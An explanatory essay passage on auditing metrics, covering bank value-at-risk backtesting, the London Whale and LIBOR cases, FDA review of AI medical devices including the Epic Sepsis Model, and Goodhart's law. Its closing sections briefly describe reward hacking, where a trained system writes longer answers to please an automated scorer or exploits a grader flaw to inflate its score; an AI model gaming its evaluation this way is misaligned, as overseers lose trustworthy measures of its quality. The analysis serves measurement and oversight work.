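The OCC followed on November 4 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners, titled after the Trump administration's name for AI. It applies mainly to the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. The OCC wants examiners to consider the consequences of failure before technical sophistication, since a simple program that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use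 of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may need to cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance, and that metrics and thresholds may vary with a system's autonomy and rate of change. The framework provides questions for examiners but sets no requirements for banks and doesn't describe what a good answer would be.

### Counting the bad days

Value-at-risk has a much more definite test. A one-day 99% value-at-risk of $10 million means a trading desk should lose more than $10 million on only 1% of days. A day with a bigger loss is called an exception. Over 250 trading days, about a year, a correct model should average 2.5 exceptions.

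In 1996 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, defined three zones based on the number of exceptions: green for zero to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. A bank's capital requirement for trading risk was based on its value-at-risk multiplied by 3 in the green zone, by 3.4 at five exceptions, and by 4 in the red zone. A bank in the yellow zone could argue that it had been unlucky, while supervisors presumed that a model in the red zone was faulty.

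If exceptions are independent and each day has a probability *q* of producing one, the chance of exactly *k* in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *q*^*k* × (1 − *q*)^(250 − *k*)

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding up the chances for each zone gives these results.

| Share of days the model really covers | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (correct) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
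| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A correct model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time. A model that covers only 98% of days, and so has twice as many exceptions as it should, stays in green about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary reduces one of these errors but increases the other. If green ended at three exceptions, the faulty model would stay in green only 26% of the time, but the correct one would leave it 24% of the time.

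More data would help. Over 1,000 days, with a limit of 14 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8% of the time and the 98% model would pass about 10% of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank will probably have changed both the model and its trades. The Basel Committee knew about this trade-off, so a bank in the yellow zone discusses its results with its supervisor and gets a higher multiplier instead of an automatic rejection.

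The count also doesn't reflect when exceptions happen. Four exceptions in one week suggest that the model reacts too slowly when markets turn, but a bank with no others that year would still be in the green zone. SR 11-7 told banks to look for such clusters and to test other percentiles as well as the 99th. SR 26-2 mentions back-testing but omits this advice.

### A better measure that is harder to check

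A deeper flaw of value-at-risk is that it doesn't measure how large the losses are on exceptions, the days when losses exceed it. A desk that loses $11 million on those days can have the same value-at-risk as one that loses $500 million.

Value-at-risk can also make spreading risk look dangerous. Suppose a bond has a 0.8% chance of defaulting and costing its owner $100 million. Its 99% value-at-risk is zero because the chance of a loss is below 1%. Two such bonds with independent risks have a 1.6% chance of at least one default, so their combined value-at-risk is $100 million. A bank could report a value-at-risk of zero by putting the bonds on separate desks and adding the two figures.

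Expected shortfall, the average loss over the worst days (for example, the worst 2.5%), avoids both problems. For one bond it is 0.8% × $100 million / 2.5%, or $32 million, and for the pair it is $64 million. Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath argued in *Coherent Measures of Risk* (1999) that a sound measure should never show a combined portfolio as riskier than the sum of its parts. Unlike value-at-risk, expected shortfall passes that test.

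The Basel Committee proposed switching to expected shortfall in 2012, and in 2016 it adopted the measure as the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting had already raised a mathematical objection in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2011), which showed that expected shortfall is not elicitable. A quantity is elicitable if some scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score only when they report its true value.

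Value-at-risk is elicitable, meaning that a scoring rule exists under which the correct forecast gets the best average score. One such rule gives a forecaster 99 penalty points for every dollar by which the loss exceeds the forecast, and 1 point for every dollar by which it falls short. Raising the forecast by a dollar removes 99 points on days with a bigger loss and adds 1 point on the rest. The two effects balance when bigger losses occur on 1% of days, which is the definition of 99% value-at-risk. Supervisors can therefore score two banks' models on the same trading record and see which does better.

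An example shows why no such rule exists for expected shortfall. To keep the arithmetic simple, it averages losses over the worst half of days instead of the worst 2.5%. In a steady market, a desk loses $10 million every day. In a jumpy market, it loses $20 million on a quarter of days and nothing on the others. The worst half averages $10 million in both markets, so a good scoring rule would have to make $10 million the best forecast in each. If half of all days come from each market, a forecast's expected score is the average of its expected scores in the two markets, so $10 million still scores best. But the desk now loses $20 million on 12.5% of days and $10 million on 50%, so the worst half averages $12.5 million and the rule favors the wrong forecast.

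Expected shortfall can be back-tested, although some commentators concluded that it could not. Acerbi and Székely pointed out in *Backtesting Expected Shortfall* (2014) that elicitability matters for ranking competing models but not for testing whether a single model is right, and they offered three such tests. Fissler and Ziegel then proved in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle* (2016) that a scoring rule exists if the forecaster reports value-at-risk and expected shortfall together.

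Under a Basel Committee compromise, expected shortfall determines capital, but supervisors still check models by counting value-at-risk exceptions. A desk loses the right to use its own model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level, or more than 30 at the 97.5% level, in a year. Counting exceptions tests the value-at-risk threshold but not the size of the losses beyond it, which expected shortfall was adopted to capture.

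The compromise is defensible, but it means that passing the back-test is only indirect evidence for the number used to set capital. Similarly, in AI, the average harm of the worst 1% of answers may be closer to what people care about than the share of answers above a set level of harm, but it is harder to verify. An auditor who has to rely on the average should also ask for the share.

### The London Whale

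The back-test helps only if someone runs it and reads the results before relying on the metric. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's spare deposits, lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012. Its trades were so large that other traders called the man behind them the London Whale. JPMorgan's own task force report of January 2013 and a US Senate subcommittee's report of that March both describe what happened to the office's value-at-risk.

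In January 2012 the office exceeded its value-at-risk limit and pushed the bank over the bank-wide limit for four days. The bank raised the limits temporarily. At the end of the month it switched the office to a new value-at-risk model, which cut the reported figure by about half. This brought the office back within its limit without it selling anything, and it went on to buy much more.

A specialist in the office had built the new model, although he had never built a value-at-risk model before. JPMorgan's Model Review Group, which was independent of the office, had to approve it, and the office pressed for quick approval because it was over its limit. Bank policy did not require back-testing before approval, and according to the task force, the group asked for only a little back-testing and did not analyse the results properly. The group also knew that the model ran on spreadsheets into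 which someone copied data by hand. It approved the model on condition that the office automate the copying, but the office never finished doing so.

One spreadsheet mistakenly divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new values instead of their average. For a rate that went from 100 to 110, the formula gave a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force thought this error had probably halved the measured volatility and so lowered the value-at-risk.

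In April JPMorgan reported an average first-quarter value-at-risk of $67 million for the office. On May 10 it replaced the new model with the old one and corrected the figure for the same portfolio to $129 million.

Other measures had reflected the portfolio's risk better. The Senate report found that the portfolio broke the bank's risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of the year. Another model, built for a new capital rule, had projected in early 2012 that the portfolio could lose $6.3 billion in a year. A senior risk manager dismissed the result as "garbage". The OCC had received notice of the breaches and of the expected fall in value-at-risk but did not follow up on either.

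SR 11-7 had been in place for nine months when JPMorgan introduced the new model, and it covered nearly every point. It warned about spreadsheets and about users not challenging results that helped them. It also recommended testing old and new versions of a model against actual results before switching. JPMorgan had an independent review group, but the group lacked either the competence or the influence to stop a bad metric. This supports SR 26-2's view that the rigour of a review matters more than where the reviewers are placed in the organisation, but it is a weak reason to make that rigour optional.

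When someone changes a metric and the score improves, an auditor can apply a test from the case by recalculating the old metric on the same data. If most of the improvement disappears, it came from the change in the metric, and whoever proposed the change should have to justify it.

### LIBOR and the people who supply the data

JPMorgan's mistake was internal, but many banks rely on outside figures. The most important used to be LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, which determined payments on contracts worth about $300 trillion. Every day, each bank on a panel estimated the interest rate it would pay to borrow from other banks. The administrator dropped the highest and lowest quarters of the estimates and averaged the rest.

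The banks had two reasons to submit false estimates. Their traders held contracts that gained or lost money with the rate, and during the financial crisis a high estimate made a bank look weak. In 2012 British and US authorities fined Barclays about $450 million for both kinds of manipulation, and other large banks later paid more. The UK regulator documented 173 requests from Barclays traders about the US dollar rate alone.

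Dropping the highest and lowest estimates did not stop a single bank from moving the rate. Suppose 16 banks submit estimates one basis point (0.01 percentage points) apart, from 5.01% to 5.16%. The middle eight run from 5.05% to 5.12% and average 5.085%. If the bank at 5.12% falsely submits 5.00% instead, its estimate is dropped, but the middle eight now run from 5.04% to 5.11% and average 5.075%. That one-basis-point fall is worth $250,000 on a three-month contract for $10 billion.

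In July 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published 19 principles for administrators of financial benchmarks (published rates and indices). The administrator is responsible for the whole process, even where others supply the data. It should manage conflicts of interest, publish its method, explain and consult on significant changes, and plan for what users will do if the benchmark ends. It should base the benchmark on real transactions where possible and publish its order of preference for different kinds of data. It should also keep records for five years and have an independent auditor, internal or external, review whether it follows the principles.

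Regulators phased out LIBOR even after its governance improved, because banks made too few of the transactions it was meant to measure. Andrew Bailey, then head of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, said in 2017 that about a dozen banks were submitting daily estimates for one version of the rate, on which they had made only 15 relevant transactions in all of 2016. With so few transactions, even honest submitters would have been guessing. The last US dollar panel closed in 2023, and the main US replacement uses actual overnight loans backed by government bonds.

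The IOSCO principles fit AI benchmarks quite well. A developer that runs a benchmark on its own model and reports the score is in much the same position as a LIBOR submitter, because both supply the data and gain from the result. An administrator that followed the principles would require the logs behind each score, announce changes to the tasks before making them, and say what happens to old scores when a benchmark closes.

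### When there is no outcome to wait for

The Basel arithmetic applies unchanged to AI. Suppose a company says its chatbot gives harmful answers in no more than 1% of conversations, and it checks 250 conversations. If the real rate is 2%, the company will find four or fewer harmful answers about 44% of the time. Unlike a bank, it doesn't need four years to get a larger sample, because a busy chatbot may have 1,000 conversations in an hour.

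AI evaluation lacks an equivalent of the trading loss. A bank knows by the next day whether it lost more than its value-at-risk, and within a few years whether a borrower repaid a loan. Later events won't show whether a meeting summary was good, or whether a chatbot's legal advice was sound unless the client happens to go to court. Evaluators instead use expert labels or an LLM judge, which are opinions and have all the problems of reference standards. Comparing an AI system with them is closer to what bankers call benchmarking than to outcomes analysis, and carries the same risk of false comfort.

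Banks can't always observe outcomes either. A lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, just as the document screener's owner never learns what was in the rejected pile. The size of a trading loss may also depend on judgement. JPMorgan's London traders had valued their own positions too favourably, and the bank later cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million. An outcome is good evidence only if someone other than the people being evaluated measures it.

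For some AI tasks, an evaluator could collect outcomes, such as whether a program crashes in the next six months, whether a forecast comes true, or whether a patient whom a triage tool sent home returns as an emergency. These outcomes take longer to gather than benchmark scores, and a vendor may replace the model before they arrive. Evaluators can follow SR 11-7's advice on slow-maturing loans, which is to use early signs in the meantime and still do the full comparison later.

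Under SR 11-7, a bank that could not back-test a model had to pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it, and make sure that senior managers knew about them. SR 26-2 drops this rule. A hospital or government department that buys an AI system could adopt the same rule by requiring a statement beside each score of whether anyone has compared the score with real outcomes.

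## How do medical device regulators examine performance metrics?

Real outcomes in medicine, such as whether patients recover, can take years to observe, so regulators have to decide which quicker measures to accept. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes that decision. It reviews many medical devices, including software, before they can be sold.

The evidence the FDA requires depends on a device's risk. Of the three risk classes, most AI devices so far have been in the middle one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Their makers generally file a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. A novel device of low or moderate risk can take the "De Novo" route instead. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence.

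### Evidence for one intended use

An application starts with the device's intended use, which covers what the device does, which patients it is for, and who will use it. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI device that could give a screening result without a doctor interpreting the images. It examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. Its intended use was limited to adults with diabetes who had not previously been diagnosed with such damage.

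The statement of intended use settles much of the choice of metric. Patients at an eye hospital tend to have more advanced disease, so good results there would be weak evidence for a device meant for a family doctor's office. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial that enrolled 900 people at ten primary care sites. For the reference standard, a specialist reading centre graded wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software was not given, which made the reference better than a second opinion on the same picture.

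The researchers set the endpoints and pass marks in advance, at 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. Among the 819 people they could analyse, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the estimate exceeded 85% but the lower end of the interval did not. An auditor who reads that a device "exceeded its target" should find out whether the target applied to the estimate or to the lower end of the interval.

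In its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the FDA asked developers to explain how they established the reference standard, keep test data separate from training data, give confidence intervals, and report results for subgroups such as women or older patients. Subgroup results are often weaker evidence than they look. If a subgroup includes 30 people with the disease and the software finds 26 of them, its sensitivity is 87%, give or take about 12 points. A study that finds no significant difference between groups may therefore simply have been too small to detect one.

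### Approving changes in advance

The Congressional Research Service notes that the FDA reviews devices on the assumption that they will stay largely the same afterward, while AI developers expect to keep changing theirs. To address this, the FDA uses predetermined change control plans, in which a developer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what result would be good enough. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the developer can then make those changes without a new submission. Congress wrote the FDA's power to allow this into law in 2022.

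Under such a plan, the FDA approves a future test without seeing its result, so any weakness in the test applies to every later version. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021), in *Approval policies for modifications to machine learning-based software as a medical device*, studied one such weakness, called bio-creep. If each update can pass with a sensitivity up to one point below that of the version it replaces, ten updates could all pass and leave the device's sensitivity ten points lower. Comparing every update with the original version prevents this cumulative loss. An auditor should also ask whether the developer has fresh test data for each update, because a test set used to guide repeated changes gradually stops being independent of them.

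### Qualifying a measurement tool

The FDA usually examines a metric as part of one device's application. However, its Medical Device Development Tools programme assesses measuring tools separately, such as questionnaires, biomarker tests and laboratory models. This is the closest thing in medicine to certifying a metric. A tool's developer submits a proposal, then evidence that the tool measures what it should and does so consistently. If the evidence is good enough, the FDA "qualifies" the tool for a stated context of use and publishes a summary of its reasons. Any company can then use the tool in that context without validating it again.

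In 2017, the Kansas City Cardiomyopathy Questionnaire became the first tool to qualify. People with heart failure use it to report their symptoms and what they can no longer do. In 2024, the FDA qualified an Apple Watch feature that estimates how much of the time a wearer has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Its context of use is as a secondary endpoint in studies of ablation devices, which treat the condition by scarring heart tissue. A company that wanted to use the same estimate to decide who needs blood thinners would need different evidence.

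An AI benchmark could in principle go through the same process. *A Pathologist-Annotated Dataset for Validating Artificial Intelligence* (Dudgeon, Wen et al., 2021) describes an FDA-led project that collected pathologists' estimates of the density of immune cells in breast cancer slides. The team hoped to qualify the dataset as a tool for testing AI. But qualification suits a benchmark less well than a questionnaire, because an AI model may have been trained on the benchmark's data, and the FDA would have to keep checking for this contamination.

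### Measures that stand in for outcomes

A surrogate endpoint is a measure researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. When a surrogate works, it shortens research by years. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial is the standard example of a case where one failed.

In the 1980s doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing this would save lives. To test that belief in a trial, doctors first tried the drugs on each patient, then randomly assigned those whose extra beats were suppressed to receive either the drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reported the deaths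 over an average of ten months.

| Cause of death | Drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart conditions | 17 | 5 |
| Not the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs reduced extra heartbeats but more than doubled the death rate. The correlation between extra beats and death was real, but it had been observed in patients who were not taking these drugs.

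The statistician Ross Prentice (1989) had just set out what a surrogate needs beyond correlation, in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*. The surrogate has to predict the true outcome, and it has to capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Write *T* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *Z* for the treatment. The second condition is then

P(*T* | *S*, *Z*) = P(*T* | *S*)

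In words, once you know a patient's surrogate result, knowing which treatment they received should tell you nothing more about their chance of dying.

Suppose half of 1,000 untreated patients have frequent extra heartbeats and a 6% risk of death, while the other half have few and a 2% risk. Forty would die. A drug reduces the share with frequent extra beats to 10%. If the beats captured the drug's whole effect, deaths would fall to 24. But if the drug also added five percentage points to everyone's risk in some other way, 74 would die. The surrogate would still correlate with death, because patients with few extra beats would have a risk four points lower than the rest, with or without the drug. Prentice's condition would fail because patients with few extra beats would have a 7% risk on the drug and a 2% risk off it.

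Checking the condition requires trials that measure both the surrogate and the outcome, although surrogates are meant to avoid the need to measure the outcome. The condition is also hard to prove, because a study that finds no leftover effect may be too small to detect one. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, proposed pooling many trials to see whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more. Even then, a relationship found for one kind of treatment may not hold for another.

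Evaluations of medical AI rely heavily on surrogate measures, which stand in for patient outcomes. GI Genius, which the FDA authorised in 2021, highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. In the main analysis, doctors found laboratory-confirmed cancerous or precancerous growths in 55.1% of patients with the software and 42.0% without it. Patients whose doctors find more of these growths get less bowel cancer later, but this may be because those doctors are more careful in general. Many of the extra growths found with the software are also small, and many of those would never have become cancer. The result shows that the software helps doctors find growths, but its effect on cancer deaths needs separate evidence.

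Evidence of how AI medical devices affect patients is rare. A 2026 study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices could link only 34 of them (2.5%) to registered prospective trials. Researchers had evaluated three on patient-centred outcomes. Some trials go unregistered, and not every device needs one. For example, software that measures organ volume can reasonably be judged on the accuracy of its measurements. Still, almost everything known about these devices concerns their outputs rather than what happened to patients.

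### The Epic Sepsis Model

By 2021 hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which supplies hospitals with electronic records, had built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The FDA had not reviewed it. In its documents for customers, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

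Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the sepsis model independently in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. They went back through 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, with a model score every 15 minutes. They counted a stay as sepsis if it met the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, or if it had a diagnosis code for sepsis along with signs of inflammation and organ failure. This gave 2,552 cases, or 7% of stays. They took the highest score in each stay, ignoring any score from after sepsis began.

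The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, within the range Epic recommended, it caught 843 of the 2,552 cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised 6,128 false alarms, about seven for each case it caught. Specificity was 83% and positive predictive value was 12%. Only 183 of the patients it caught had not received timely antibiotics, and these are the ones an alert might have helped.

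Wong and colleagues also showed how much the AUC depended on the counting rule.

| What counts as a prediction | AUC |
|---|---|
| Highest score in the stay, up to the onset of sepsis | 0.63 |
| Every score, as a prediction of sepsis within 24 hours | 0.72 |
| Every score, as a prediction of sepsis within 4 hours | 0.76 |
| Highest score in the stay, up to three hours after onset | 0.80 |

These are the same scores for the same patients. The last rule counts it as a success when the model flags sepsis after it has started, when the patient is visibly ill and staff may already be treating them. Epic's range overlaps the bottom two rows. Epic also identified sepsis from billing codes, which record what a hospital charged for and don't reliably show who was ill. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, so a rising score could partly mean that a doctor already suspected an infection.

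Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. But in 2022, the health news site STAT reported, Epic released a new version that relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients first. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra et al., 2024) tested the original version on 77,582 hospital stays. Its AUC was 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It did about as well as guessing on scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, a test doctors order when they suspect a serious infection.

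The model may still have been of some use. At the MetroHealth hospital in Cleveland, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients so that staff saw the model's alerts for only some of them. The patients whose alerts were shown got antibiotics sooner (after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0) and spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital. One small trial in one emergency department can't vindicate a model that missed two-thirds of cases in Michigan. But the trial measured the alerts' effect on patients, which is what matters, and an auditor with only the AUC would have expected the model to fail.

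The FDA indicated in September 2022 guidance that software for detecting a condition like sepsis from patient data counts as a medical device. It authorised one such product, Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, in April 2024. If the FDA had reviewed Epic's sepsis model in the same way, a reviewer would probably have asked at what point in a patient's care the evaluation stopped counting the model's predictions.

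### The 2026 discussion paper

A chatbot that takes a patient's history is harder to test than a sepsis model that outputs a number, because the chatbot can receive any input and may answer differently each time. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, not guidance, about such devices. On the paper's web page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA says that it is not proposing any policy change or setting expectations for evidence, and that the paper does not address whether its ideas fit within existing law. Covington warns in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later.

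In a discussion paper on generative AI medical devices, the FDA proposes first rating each function on how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong answer could be. The device would then go through a process similar to a doctor's training, with exams followed by supervised practice. The exams, which the FDA calls benchmarking, would test the finished device and not just the general-purpose model inside it. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reproduces the ten proposed elements. The FDA would choose among them depending on the device.

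| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device escalates as symptoms develop, and whether it does so too rarely or too often |
| Staying in scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation draws it outside its role, and whether it refuses proper requests |
| Uncertainty | Whether it sounds confident about contested or outdated information |
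| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions, patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, implausible values |
| Communication | Language the patient understands, without coercion or encouragement to over-trust the device |
| Robustness | Stable results across repeated runs, rephrasing and long conversations |
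| Subgroups | Performance across demographic groups, dialects, accents and literacy levels |
| Agentic conduct | Noticing when a tool fails, and getting a person's approval before doing anything irreversible |

Much of this measurement is sound. A symptom checker that sent everyone to hospital would have perfect sensitivity for emergencies but would fail on the first element. Keeping the elements separate also matters, because a device that scored 95% on nine of them and 40% on recognising emergencies would have a respectable-looking average of 89.5%.

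The FDA suggests that developers fix their methods and acceptance criteria beforehand, and that the experts who judge the answers be independent of both the device company and the developer of the underlying model. These expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". Innolitics, a consultancy that builds LLM judges for clients, welcomes this as permission to use them. It advises checking the judge against a human-graded sample, which the earlier evidence on LLM judges strongly supports. Developers can easily document that a judge comes from an unconnected company, but it may still share the device's mistakes if both models learned from the same texts.

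The FDA also recognises that public benchmarks can suffer from contamination, saturation (scores too high to distinguish between systems) and unrepresentative cases. Question 10 of the paper's 26 concerns benchmark validity, and the FDA leaves it to commenters to say how a developer would demonstrate it. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering whether independent third parties could run the benchmarking, hold the datasets or adjudicate answers. Developers would find it harder to train on a test that a third party keeps secret, but someone would still have to check that the third party's reference answers are correct.

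In remarks that the FDA summarised, its scientist Aldo Badano warned that automated judges may let information leak from one model to another. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* (2025) says human experts pick up clinical cues that automated metrics miss.

### From benchmark to clinic

Because a device can pass an exam and fail in a clinic, the FDA proposes a second stage called clinical confirmation. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists five forms it could take:

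1. Retrospective evaluation runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. Shadow deployment runs it on current patients but hides the output from those treating them.
3. Standardised patient interactions use actors trained to present a case.
4. Clinician adjudication has doctors judge the device's work on real cases.
5. A prospective study, which may be a randomised trial, follows patients while the device is in use.

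Wong and colleagues' study of sepsis alerts took the first of these forms and was done after hospitals had bought the product. Shadow deployment would have shown whether the score rose before doctors acted. Neither could show whether the alerts helped anyone, and the Cleveland trial was needed for that. The FDA says a prospective study "might not" be necessary in every case, which is reasonable for a device that drafts a leaflet. But the first four forms would not answer the main question about a device that adjusts insulin doses, which is whether it helps patients.

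When no single answer is right, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice", as quoted in Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Another option is to compare a clinician using the device with the device alone. The choice affects both the standard the device must meet and the cost of testing it. Suppose the device and the median clinician each agree with an expert panel 80% of the time, on separate sets of 300 cases. The margin of error on the difference is about 6.4 percentage points, so the study couldn't rule out that the device is five points worse. The FDA asks for advice on sample sizes.

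After launch, the FDA might want developers to repeat the benchmarks against preset thresholds, have clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Repeating a fixed benchmark can reveal that the model has changed, for instance because the supplier of the underlying model updated it without telling the device company. Clinician review can reveal that the real patients have become older or sicker, which a benchmark with fixed patients can't. Some alarms will be due to chance. If clinicians read 500 conversations a month and at least 90% must be acceptable, a device with a true rate of 91% will fail about one month in five.

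### What the comments said

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. Much of the argument is about the agency's suggestion that it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of a device in one population, months before anyone uses it, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company. Innolitics would gain commercially from the change, but it is right that these studies are narrow and early. The FDA is already trying something similar in its TEMPO pilot, which lets companies collect real-world data without premarket authorisation, according to MedTech Dive.

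In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA will let later data fill gaps in the evidence. The agency has said before that it could, but in her experience it has been reluctant to do so. Lenz also notes that developers should derive acceptance criteria from a specification of what the device has to do, but the FDA doesn't discuss how to write one for a device with open-ended outputs. Without that specification, prespecifying the criteria ensures only that they are set in advance.

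Business groups mostly object to the word "competency". In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a lobby group, supports the two risk scales as a guide to evidence but not as a new way of classifying devices. It wants developers to test specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a certificate of competence would imply a general ability that nobody had measured. This argument is sound measurement theory, and it also helps the Chamber's lobbying. But patients will bring problems that aren't on the list of tested tasks, without knowing there is a list.

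Some lawyers question whether the FDA has any authority over devices that do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. US states license doctors, so the FDA's use of licensing language may have prompted the challenge.

Hospitals and doctors are more concerned with who checks the devices. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want developers to be accountable for safety and performance because, in the groups' view, developers are best placed to evaluate their own products. The American College of Surgeons took a similar position on monitoring when it responded to an earlier FDA request in 2025, Healthcare Dive reports, and some rural hospitals may have nobody to do the monitoring. Patients who responded to the 2025 request wanted metrics closer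 to their own experience, in which device errors lead to extra appointments and tests.

Developers know their products best, but they can't see a hospital's records unless the hospital shares them, and it took a hospital's own records to show how Epic's sepsis model performed there. ECRI, an independent non-profit that investigates patient safety, has a contract to track devices in hospitals and could collect some of this information. The information will be more useful to an auditor if it includes the software version and the alert cut-off, because a sensitivity of 33% at a score of 6 doesn't show how well the model detects sepsis at a hospital that set its alerts at 8.

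## How are metrics gamed, and can an audit detect it?

Epic's sepsis model had an AUC of 0.63 or 0.80 depending on which of its predictions the evaluators counted. When scoring choices can change a result that much, anyone who profits from a high score has a reason to look for the scoring rule, test or system version that produces one. Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and it doesn't always involve dishonesty.

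### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes him as saying that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. Most people know a later version, that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law that David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant identified.

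Regressional Goodhart happens because a measure is only partly correlated with the goal. In an example from *Embedded Agency*, a basketball team that drafts players on height alone gets better players than average, but not as good as their height suggests. Extremal Goodhart happens when selection goes beyond the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, would have been a poor pick because he needed leg braces to walk.

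Causal Goodhart happens when a third factor affects both the measure and the goal, so raising the measure alone does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both long and good, so an automated scorer may learn to reward length, and a system trained to score well will write longer answers that are no better. The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats without saving lives failed in a similar way. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody manipulates the measure, as banks did when they submitted false LIBOR estimates.

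### The best of 100 candidates

Simply choosing the top scorer is enough to produce the regressional kind. Suppose each candidate's score *S* is its true quality *Q* plus an independent error *E*, and both are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The variances add up to 2, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5. Its expected quality is

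E[*Q* | *S*] = *S* × Var(*Q*) / (Var(*Q*) + Var(*E*)) = *S*/2

or about 1.8. The other half of the score is luck, and on a new test the winner would score about 1.8.

| Candidates | Average score of the winner | Its average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |

Picking the winner is still worthwhile here, since an average candidate has a quality of 0. But the more candidates there are, the more the winning score overstates the quality the buyer gets.

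Larger errors can make selection useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. The harm can arise if, for instance, each candidate in the example has a 1% chance of having found a flaw in the grader that adds 10 points to its score. With 10 candidates, the winner's average quality is about 1.0. With 100, there is a 63% chance that at least one has found the flaw, and the winner's average quality falls to about 0.8.

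### Developers who choose their best result

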